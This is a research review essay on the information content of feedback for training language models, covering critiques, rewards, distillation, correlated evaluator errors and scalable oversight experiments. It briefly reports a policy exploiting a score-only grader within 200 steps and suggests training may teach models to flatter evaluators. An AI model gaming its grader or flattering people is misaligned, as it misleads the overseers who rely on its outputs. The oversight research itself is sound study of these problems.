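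Even the rubric method used few of its critiques to write rubrics. For stories, a strong model wrote each of 20 rubrics from ten graded examples, and Ye and Benton used 800 more examples to measure which rubric agreed best with the expert. They also tried sending the expert the stories on which the grader was least consistent, or those on which it disagreed with the expert most. Neither worked better than picking stories at random, although in theory choosing queries well can exponentially reduce the number of labels a learner needs.

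Critiquing recent outputs mattered more. When Ye and Benton restarted training from scratch on the story task, graders that had seen critiques of later stories recovered the full gain. The first grader, which had seen only critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. A critique seems to help the grader mainly with outputs like the one it addresses.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the grader needs the expert's scores. They showed the grader the critique of a story, with or without the score, and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the extra information and fine-tuned the grader on the rest, so that it would learn to reach similar judgements without that information. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores, and both recovered about 80% of the gain from 3,000 initial samples and 1,500 more at each update.

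A grader that learned only from scores was much less robust than the graders that learned from full gradings. It received as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, with 20,000 samples at the start and 10,000 at each update, but the model still began to exploit it within 200 training steps after every update.

This looks like strong evidence that words carry useful information that scores lack, but some of the other graders' advantage may come from reasoning before scoring. They wrote out an assessment first, while the score-only grader predicted a number directly through an added output layer. Separating the two effects would require a grader that writes an assessment but learns only from scores.

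Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they note that results varied considerably between runs with identical data, though less than between methods. They tested only two tasks and compared critiques with scores only on the stories. An expert model that writes a critique and then scores the same output may be more consistent than a person would be.

The experiment measured the savings in number of outputs graded, but not in time. If a person needs five minutes to read and score a research plan, grading a tenth as many plans would save time only if reading and critiquing each one took less than 50 minutes. That seems achievable, since she has to read the plan in either case.

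### Second attempts guided by a critique

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so researchers can measure directly whether a critique helps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, took a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. It still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. They gave it one of three kinds of critique on these questions and let it try again:

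| Critique | Share of failed questions it then solved |
|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 7.1% |
| The solution is incorrect, with the right final answer | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step assessment | 55.4% |

The correct final answer carries more bits than a verdict alone, but it didn't help the model repair its solution. The step-by-step critiques did help, though not only by locating the error. They came from a stronger model and could include parts of the correct calculation, so some may have worked more like demonstrations.

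Zhang and colleagues then built such second attempts into training. Their method, Critique-GRPO, extends GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When every answer to a question fails, the model revises its answers using critiques and learns from the revisions too. With step-by-step critiques, Critique-GRPO solved an average of 47.1% of problems across eight benchmarks, compared with 42.7% for the better of two methods that used only numerical rewards.

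Only part of that gain comes from the words in the critiques. Critique-GRPO still reached 44.6% when the critique was just the verdict, although "incorrect" adds no information to a reward of zero. About two of the 4.4 points must therefore come from something else, such as the second attempt or the way training uses it. A test in which Zhang and colleagues added the changes one at a time also supports this. Language feedback with a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, selecting better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to correct steps that the model had given low probability added 3.1. The 0.6 points probably understate what critiques contribute, because the later changes need critiques to produce revisions worth selecting.

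A system can also learn from feedback by revising the model's instructions, without changing its parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the system on a few tasks and collects text about what happened, such as compiler error messages or the criteria an answer failed. A language model reads this text and rewrites the instructions, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores higher on the same tasks.

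On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA reached an average score of 54.9, against 48.9 for GRPO and 45.2 for the original system. GRPO scored higher only on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 38 against GEPA's 32. GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. Most of GEPA's runs were used only to measure whether a new version was better. On four of the tasks, it matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from 102, 32, 6 and 179 runs.

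One sentence of instruction can change how a model handles every later task, which may explain why so few runs were enough. But such an instruction helps only if the model already has the skill and lacks a description of what to do. When Ye and Benton tried the same kind of prompt optimisation with a few hundred to a few thousand expert samples, it recovered a quarter of the possible gain on research plans and none on stories. GEPA also differs from GRPO in both the feedback it uses and what it adjusts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

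Improvement can be hard to detect when no program can check the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that when a model revised a flawed response, a larger share of its changes were substantive rather than stylistic if it had a user's feedback. Yet for a large model, the revisions written without feedback did better in the evaluation, which the paper attributes to a problem with the evaluation.

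### When the critique is fluent but wrong

A wrong critique does more damage when it rules out more candidates. Suppose the learner in the reasoning problem has the first two steps right and the third wrong, but the evaluator convinces it that the second step is the first mistake. The learner is left with 9,000 of the 100,000 candidates, and all 9,000 are wrong. If she also offers a replacement for the second step, it is left with 1,000, also all wrong. If she had said only that the solution was wrong, she would have been right, and the learner would have ruled out just that one incorrect candidate.

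Whether the learner recovers from a mistaken critique depends on what the critic says next. If she proposed a replacement step and judges the next attempt correctly, she will object to her own replacement, which immediately shows that one of her two critiques was wrong. If she gave only the position of the supposed error, the learner may waste nine more tries before it runs out of options for the second step. But if she has a misconception, she will keep accepting the wrong step, and no contradiction will appear.

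Bar Oz and colleagues prove that mistaken feedback can lead a learner to make far more mistakes when it comes as explanations than when it comes as labels. Suppose a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect evaluator, and the actual evaluator departs from her own rule in k rounds. With labels alone, the learner makes k mistakes plus a number on the order of √(kd) + d. With explanations, the learner can always keep its mistakes to (k + 1)d + k, but for some classes no learner can do better than (k + 1)d − k − 2. If d = 10 and k = 20, the limit for those classes is between 188 and 230 mistakes with explanations, compared with 20 plus a number on the order of 24 with labels.

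In the class used to prove this, explanations reveal nothing about the target until the learner has ten that refer to the same cited example. A single false label can make the learner cite a bad example, which makes the explanations that follow worthless, and the learner can't discover this until it has made ten mistakes. False labels do much less damage in other classes, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open why.

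The guarantee for HELiX weakens in a similar way. If the verifier's loss for the true target is too high by Δ on average, the regret bound gains a term on the order of √Δ times the number of tries. More feedback of the same kind doesn't remove this term.

Language models can be poor at resisting bad feedback. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which chemistry models were told their first answer was wrong, whether or not it was. They abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and repaired only about 6% of the wrong ones. The message carried no information, so the models should have checked their answers and usually kept them, but they treated it as an instruction to change. The harm was greatest after preference optimisation. A detailed false critique could be more persuasive than this bare verdict, though it would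 also give the model a specific claim to check. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that training on full critiques may itself teach models to follow them indiscriminately.

An independent test of the result gives some protection against bad critiques, because the critique then only suggests what to try and the test determines what to keep. Only 60% of the step-by-step critiques in Zhang and colleagues' analysis were valid, yet the model used them to solve more than half of the questions it had failed. A bad critique there only wastes an attempt, since the final answer shows whether the revision worked. GEPA likewise discards any new instructions that don't raise the score.

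That protection disappears if the critique and the test share a source. When Critique-GRPO trains on step-by-step critiques, the reward comes from the critic's verdict, so the critic can cause an error in the revision and then reward it. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the same expert model wrote the critiques and measured the final quality, so if it misjudged what makes a good story, learning that mistake would have counted as success.

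## How much of the signal training uses

Most of the counts so far describe how much a learner could get from feedback if it made full use of it. Developers train language models by adjusting parameters according to a fixed rule, which can leave much of the information in a verdict unused. Training on a demonstration can also make the model store many details that are irrelevant to the target.

### Bits per demonstration and per attempt

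*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares two common ways of training a model to solve problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a demonstration, which presents as many bits as the model would need to encode it, or −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts this at about 1 bit per token (a word or a piece of one) for typical training text. At that rate, the 200-word demonstration on the seasons, at about 270 tokens, would present about 270 bits. This is a tenth of the estimate based on Shannon's figures, because a language model predicts English much better than letter statistics do, but most of the bits still concern wording.

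In reinforcement learning, the model makes k attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. The model wrote the attempts itself, so only the rewards carry information about the target. Together they carry at most k times the entropy of a single reward. The table follows a calculation in the essay *bits per sample* and compares 16 attempts with a demonstration that consists only of the one right answer.

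| Success rate | Most bits from 16 attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Bits from being shown the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 15% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.6% | 10 |

The usual training methods extract even less of the signal when success is rare. GRPO compares attempts only with others in the same group, so if all 16 attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them. At a 1% success rate, that happens 85% of the time.

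Even at a 50% success rate, 16 bits is a generous estimate for a maths problem. Suppose every attempt gives either 12 or 15 as its answer, and one of these is right. The first reward shows which one, which determines the other 15 rewards, so the whole group carries 1 bit about the answer. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *How Low Can You Go* that attempts at the same problem are correlated, so they spread their attempts across different problems.

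Thinking Machines also explains why a longer attempt doesn't give the update more information about the reward. In the basic form of these methods, called policy gradients, each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is whatever would make the attempt more probable, which depends only on the model and its attempt. The number, called the advantage, measures how good the attempt was, and only it depends on the reward. If the advantage can take B values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, however long the attempt or large the model. Other algorithms could learn more from an attempt, for example by training the model to predict how its environment responds.

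### Why a few relevant bits can be enough

The number of bits doesn't limit how much a model can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, proves that choosing one of N finished training runs adds at most log₂ N bits about what counts as correct, so choosing among eight runs adds at most 3 bits. But one bit can be enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one, if both already exist.

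Rewards also separate behaviour that affects success from behaviour that doesn't, which demonstrations can't do by themselves. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at problems. Half of them include a check of the arithmetic, and half, independently, open with "Okay". Of the 500 with a check, 300 succeed and 200 fail. Of the 500 that open with "Okay", about half succeed. Reinforcing successes and discouraging failures gives checking a net push of 100, while the pushes on "Okay" roughly cancel, leaving a chance difference of around 22. With 100 times as many attempts, the push towards checking grows a hundredfold, while the chance difference grows only tenfold.

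A demonstration that opens with "Okay" and checks its arithmetic doesn't indicate which of these habits matters. Fine-tuning makes both more probable, and each uses some of the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning should need more trainable parameters than reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

### Training 13 numbers

To test this, they had to shrink the trainable part of a model far below the usual size. Developers often freeze a model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, but for an 8-billion-parameter model even the smallest standard adapter has about 3 million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

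W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the strongest components of W itself, the matrices P are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. If every layer shares these numbers, a single one can modify the whole network.

The adapter's size limits how much information training can store in it. Its thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits in total, so at most 208 bits can pass from the feedback into the model, apart from a few bits through the choice of settings such as the learning rate.

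Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters, while the reinforcement learning run trained 13. That run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Its rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits, and the 13 parameters could store at most 1/430 of that. They also could not store the answers to 7,500 problems, so the model must have learned something more general.

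The 15-point gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. For their experiments with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues use starting scores from earlier work, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 parameters raises that only to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected format. The harder tests give better evidence of a real improvement. Across six maths benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained.

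Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve this way. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may already have been trained on similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

Kulkarni and colleagues reproduced the effect without gradients. Their method tries values for the few trainable parameters and counts how many problems the model solves. It then fits a statistical model of how the pass rate depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next values. A count out of n problems carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, because it doesn't record which problems were solved. Across ten models from four families, the method matched or exceeded GRPO's gains with up to four parameters,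 though its clearest leads were on Qwen models.

They also tested the models with each one always writing its most likely next token. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, their method passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts on average, while GRPO used 101,000. So at most about 2,000 bits of reward were enough for an improvement that took GRPO 50 times as many attempts. The comparison somewhat favours their method because, unlike GRPO, it could train directly for this setting.

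The claim that small adapters need sparse rewards has less support. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model to teach one with a TinyLoRA adapter. The teacher graded every token its student wrote. On maths, this gave 10% higher training rewards than direct reinforcement learning with the same kind of tiny adapter and the same number of steps. A very small adapter could therefore learn from a signal containing many more numbers. Supervised fine-tuning may have done worse in the earlier experiment because the model had to absorb the unfamiliar style of solutions written by somebody else, rather than because of the number of bits itself.

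### A signal for every token

This kind of teaching is called on-policy distillation. The model in training, the student, writes an attempt, and a teacher model reports how probable it finds each token. The student's signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

which is positive where the teacher favours the token more than the student does. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* argues that an attempt of N tokens then teaches a number of bits proportional to N, whereas a final reward teaches a fixed number. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the labs that use the method all justify it in much the same way.

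Thinking Machines trained a model on maths by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the trained model in fewer than ten steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less computing power.

But the token signals in this experiment can't have carried more information about what makes an answer correct than the final rewards did. The teacher started as the same model as the student and learned the task only from those rewards, so the data processing inequality sets this limit. The signals gave the student the result of the teacher's long search, so the student didn't have to repeat it.

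The same applies when a model teaches itself. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model sees the outcome of its attempt, writes a short reflection, and then uses that reflection to grade new attempts token by token. The paper counts the information in this feedback as proportional to length. But if the outcome was only pass or fail, the reflection adds at most one bit about the target to what the model already knew. The method can still work well because it helps the model work out which steps to change.

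Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much each additional token contributes. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter student model attempt one maths problem 64 times, then trained it on the teacher's signals for only the first part of each attempt, varying the length of that part from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Accuracy on other problems improved little beyond 1,024 tokens, although the longest setting provided seven times as many signals.

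Later tokens might teach less, or they might repeat what earlier ones teach. To find out, Yao and colleagues split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks, trained a separate copy of the student on each, and measured how much of the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-probabilities closed. Training on a block closed 91.7–92.7% of the gap on that block, so even the last block was easy to learn from. It also closed 46.5–70.4% of the gap on the other blocks.

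Different parts of an attempt call for similar parameter changes, so much of the signal is shared. The average similarity between the updates from 128-token blocks was 0.526 for maths and 0.680 for programming, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This overlap doesn't translate into bits, but it does mean that counting tokens overstates the new signal.

After Yao and colleagues subtracted the shared direction, what remained beyond the first 1,024 tokens hardly agreed between two independent sets of attempts (0.071 on the same scale). It could be noise or useful advice about mistakes that occur in only one attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore kept the later tokens but used them less often by cutting off attempts at random lengths. On maths, this gave slightly higher accuracy than full-length training and used about 45% as much compute per update.

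### From automatic rewards to people

The experiments with tiny adapters used programs to check answers, which took almost no time. A person who spent one minute on each of the 90,000 attempts in the GSM8K run would need 1,500 hours to produce an update of 208 bits. The 2,000 attempts that Kulkarni and colleagues needed would take the same person 33 hours. The size of the final update is therefore almost no guide to how much human time is needed to find it.

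People also make mistakes, so 16 independent verdicts from an evaluator who is right 70% of the time carry at most 1.9 bits instead of 16. Nobody can state how probable each token of an answer should be, so token-level signals have to come from a model that already behaves as wanted. A person can still mark where an answer goes wrong. Because the information from different tokens overlaps, a few well-placed remarks might provide much of the same information as token-level signals, but none of these experiments tested this.

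The closest evidence on human preferences is much less extreme. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment on LLaMA-7B in which RLHF with an ordinary small adapter matched or slightly beat training the whole model. This suggests that preference training doesn't need billions of adjustable parameters, but it doesn't show that a few hundred bits would be enough.

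The number of bits needed depends on what the model already contains. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that makes a pretrained model reach a given score, counting any examples, prompts or adapter as part of the program. A program of 4,358 bits brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the unmodified pretrained models scored above 29.6%. The best instruction-following scores required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist, and they exclude the data and computing power used to find the programs.

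A small number of verdicts can pick out an ability only if the model already shows it some of the time, and verdicts can't easily teach a model facts it has never seen. When Thinking Machines wanted a model to answer questions about the company's internal documents, the model had to get that information from the text, and training on the documents raised accuracy from 18% to as much as 43%.

Everything people want may also be harder to pick out than a way of doing maths. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures the mutual information between a designer's true reward function and the one an AI system receives, and argues that safe behaviour would require an impractically large number of bits. On that view, a pretrained model may need very little feedback to become good at a task, but far more than anyone can supply before it can safely pursue a goal unsupervised.

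## When the evaluator misjudges the task

More feedback can correct evaluators' random errors but not their systematic ones. Suppose each evaluator is right 70% of the time. If their errors are random, meaning that one person's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely, a majority vote of 101 evaluators is wrong on only about one in 77,000 questions. But if a shared false belief misleads all of them on the same 30% of questions, the error is systematic, and the majority is wrong on those questions however many people vote.

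Most groups fall somewhere in between, and a group's majority vote can be less accurate than its individual members. Suppose that each evaluator is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up 60% of the total, and 40% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Each evaluator is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 such evaluators gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong, so it is right only 61% of the time.

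In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters must often have been wrong about the same sentences.

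Language models that stand in for human evaluators share errors too. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators, then n evaluators are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in the sense that their average vote is equally steady. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a ρ of 0.391 for nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, although independent errors would almost never produce such a result. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a ρ of 0.206 for ten models, which makes them worth 3.5, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. The formula levels off at 1/ρ. Any number of models as similar as those nine would be worth at most 2.6 independent ones.

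### What feedback cannot convey

Changing the form of feedback doesn't help with something the evaluator never noticed. Let U be the target, H the judgement she forms about it, and Y the feedback she gives. If her feedback depends on the target only through her judgement, the data-processing inequality says that

I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; H)

Someone who already knew the evaluator's judgement H would learn nothing more about the target U from her feedback Y, so H and Y together carry no more information about U than H does alone. Y alone can't carry more than the two together, so it carries no more information about U than H does.

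Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether the Earth's tilt or its distance from the Sun causes the seasons, and would judge two replies the same way whichever explanation were true. She can pick one of the replies, score both out of 100, or write a 2,000-word critique. Whichever she does, her feedback carries zero bits about which explanation is right, though the critique may carry thousands of bits about her writing preferences.

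An evaluator whose misconception makes her always pick the worse reply provides as much information as one who always picks the better reply, if the learner knows to reverse her verdicts. But to know that, the learner needs some other source of information about which reply is better.

### A floor on the error

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, splits feedback into two stages, judgement and expression. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can pass on, and the feedback can't carry more than the smaller of the two. If the evaluator's judgement holds 1 bit about the target, a ten-point scale still conveys at most 1 bit, although it could carry 3.3. If her judgement holds 5 bits and she can only pick one of two replies, the limit is again 1 bit, but a richer form of feedback would raise it. Cao considers judgement the usual bottleneck, citing research on how people simplify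 problems, but doesn't measure either capacity.

Cao then uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to turn limited capacity into a minimum error. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and the learner guesses one after receiving an answer worth C bits. It had log₂ M bits of uncertainty at the start, so at least log₂ M − C bits remain. Someone could remove all of that by saying whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit, and naming the true target when it is wrong, which takes at most log₂ M bits. If the guess is wrong with probability P, then

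log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P log₂ M

and therefore

P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets and 1 bit of capacity, the probability of a wrong guess, P, is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%. If a right guess has zero loss and every wrong guess has the maximum loss, the expected loss is at least 80% of the maximum. Reducing that lower bound to 10% would take 8 bits of capacity.

The true error can be much higher than this lower bound. A single yes-or-no answer can lead the learner to at most two different guesses, so the learner can be right for at most two of the 1,024 targets, and its error is at least 99.8%.

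### What counts as one answer

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". This seems to contradict the length problem, in which ten correct yes-or-no answers were enough to identify one of 1,024 limits.

The two results differ in how answers are counted. In Cao's bound, the learner gets a single answer about the target it has to act on. Adding labels to the dataset adds answers about other targets, each chosen independently. For example, 1,000 strangers might each have their own length limit and each answer one question about it. If all limits are equally likely, the learner can infer nothing about the last person's limit from the other 999 answers.

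Developers usually collect many answers about one target. If the errors in those answers are independent, n answers can carry up to n times as much information as one, and the floor falls accordingly. If every answer comes from the same 1-bit judgement, the data-processing inequality applies to all the answers together, and the floor stays where it was:

| Yes-or-no answers about one of 1,024 targets | Floor, up to 1 new bit per answer | Floor, all answers from one 1-bit judgement |
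|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 9 | 0% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 80% |

If evaluators are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, each answer carries at most 0.12 bits, so they need to give at least 76 answers before the floor reaches zero. Random error therefore slows learning but doesn't permanently limit it. The floor persists if a developer keeps asking one person about the same impression, or if many evaluators learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

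Cao also suggests that once a learner has extracted all the useful information, further training makes it fit the evaluators' habits, which could explain why models learn to flatter people. That is plausible for habits that evaluators share, but the paper doesn't test it.

### Unlimited labels

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) derives a lower bound on the learner's error that remains even with unlimited labels. With enough labels, the learner ends up with a model that fits them as well as possible. Rodriguez Dominguez assumes that any such model's error on the true target is at least γ higher than the best available model's, so more labels cannot reduce the gap below γ.

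This proof assumes systematic error. With the 101 evaluators who make independent mistakes, the most common label on every question is the right one. If the true rule is among the available models, it fits the labels best, so γ is zero and there is no floor. With evaluators who share a false belief, the best-fitting model reproduces it, and γ is 30%. Independent noise like that of the 101 evaluators doesn't create a floor, although Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one of its three sources, along with distorted preferences and the limits of language.

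The paper restates its argument in six mathematical frameworks, with uneven results. One version needs no assumption about which model fits best. For example, suppose evaluators react to a summary of a medical trial the same way whether or not its main figure is right, and the figure is right 60% of the time. A learner that relies on them will have an error rate of at least 40% when judging such figures, however many labels it gets.

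Training on human preferences need not produce a worse system when the evaluators' bias differs between behaviours, although another version of the claim says it must. If evaluators exaggerate every difference in reward by a factor of two, their bias differs between behaviours, but they still rate the best behaviour highest.

The experiments don't establish a floor either. Reward models that Rodriguez Dominguez trained only on human preferences picked the preferred reply in 40–44% of test pairs. Guessing would get 50%, so the setup probably had a fault. In a test on school maths problems, a reward model without outside help picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Adding another signal raised accuracy to 100%, but that signal gave the model the answer by marking which solution was correct.

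Outside signals can still help, because running a program or looking up a source can give the evaluator information she didn't have. The inequality that limits her feedback also implies that anything that lets her perceive more before she answers would improve it.

### Judging long outputs in parts

Sometimes an evaluator misjudges an output only because it is too long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals and another carries them out, could make oversight easier. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, work out when it does.

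Suppose an essay consists of 100 arguments of 100 words each, and the evaluator can reliably judge anything up to 100 steps long. She can't judge all 10,000 words at once, but she can judge one argument or an outline of 100 points. The system therefore learns a high-level policy, which chooses the points, and low-level policies, which write them out. Yan and Lipton assume that someone can specify what each point should achieve and that the system can achieve it within the space allowed.

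An evaluator who gives scores needs to score only the parts. The learner adds a large bonus when a part ends where the outline says it should, because even an eloquent argument can spoil everything after it if it ends in the wrong place. The bonus is at least twice the number of steps in the whole output, and each step earns a reward of at most 1, so high step rewards can't make up for missing the goal. Yan and Lipton prove that the losses from imperfect parts then add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning method, the average loss per output shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving the loss takes four times as many outputs.

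Comparisons of parts may not be enough because, like comparisons within a prompt, they don't show which improvements matter most. Yan and Lipton prove that for some tasks, the learner's loss stays the same however many comparisons of parts it gets. The evaluator may also have to compare outlines, and there are two ways to do this:

- She can judge an outline by how well the system would write it at present. Halving the error that comes from the parts then takes four times as many comparisons of parts, but she has to keep track of the system's abilities as they change.
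- She can judge it as if the system would write every part perfectly. This is easier for her, but her answers no longer match what the system produces, and halving the same error can take 16 times as many comparisons.

These rates also depend on the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of known features. If comparisons of parts already reveal all the weights that matter, the evaluator doesn't need to judge outlines.

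The guarantee is only relative to the best essay that the chosen way of setting goals allows. The method also limits the length of what the evaluator judges, but not how much she has to know. Each new argument in the essay builds on everything written so far, so she may need to remember page 2 to see that page 30 contradicts it. And if she is wrong about what causes the seasons, she will misjudge the sentence that explains them, however short the passage.

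Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a form of splitting with people. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, sent those it had answered with low confidence to a person, and then combined all the answers. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, didn't change on three tests of spotting deception, and fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The samples were small, since the whole test set had only 122 questions from eight sources.

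Better human judgement probably explains little of the gain on long texts, because the model sent people only 0.5% of the smaller questions for those texts. The deception tests failed because the model divided conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Showing evaluators an AI's work

An AI system can also help by pointing out things the evaluator might miss. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early result. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant answered hard questions more accurately than the assistant did alone or than they did without it.

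Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less hopeful explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they already knew it and accepting the assistant's answer otherwise. That strategy stops working when the assistant knows everything they know.

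Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The table compares this experiment with two others on questions where the AI was unsure. In one, Jain and colleagues showed raters search results and quotations, and in the other, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers.

| Experiment | People alone | People with help | AI alone |
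|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Xu, Dahmani and colleagues | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

Help raised accuracy in all three. But accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because a person who always agrees with the AI is as accurate as the AI and contributes nothing. A person's answers are useful for oversight only if they help show when the AI is wrong.

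In the study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of them. People rejected that answer in 72 of the 192 cases and rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Roughly estimated, a person's final answer therefore carried about 0.03 bits of information on whether the model was wrong, and it took about seven minutes. Always agreeing with the model would have raised people's accuracy to 75% but reduced this information to zero.

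A developer can save human time by asking people only about cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues did this with 280 of their 1,918 sentences. Accuracy on the full set was 87.7% with the AI alone, 89.3% when people decided the uncertain cases without help, and 91.3% when they also saw the search results and quotations.

The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried it on a wider range of tasks, where it scored only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

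Results for AI-written critiques of code are less certain. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about research at OpenAI, describes a model trained to find bugs. People who saw its critiques were better on average at telling working code from faulty code, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The same talk describes a way to make a model's output easier to check. Researchers trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that would convince a smaller model, while a rival tried to convince the smaller model of wrong solutions. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged solutions faster and more accurately. Ordinary training for correct answers made people's judgements less accurate. However, the more checkable model solved fewer problems than it could have.

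### When help misleads

An AI's conclusions can persuade an evaluator even when they are wrong. When Jain and colleagues added the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations, raters were right on 84–86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. These effects cancelled out, so there was no significant gain overall. With only the search results and quotations, raters did better where the AI's verdict was right and no worse where it was wrong. Unlike a quotation, a verdict gives raters little new evidence and mostly tells them what to answer.

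The same people's unaided accuracy on the full set later rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Help that works for beginners may therefore need to be replaced as they learn.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people two possible answers from an AI. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

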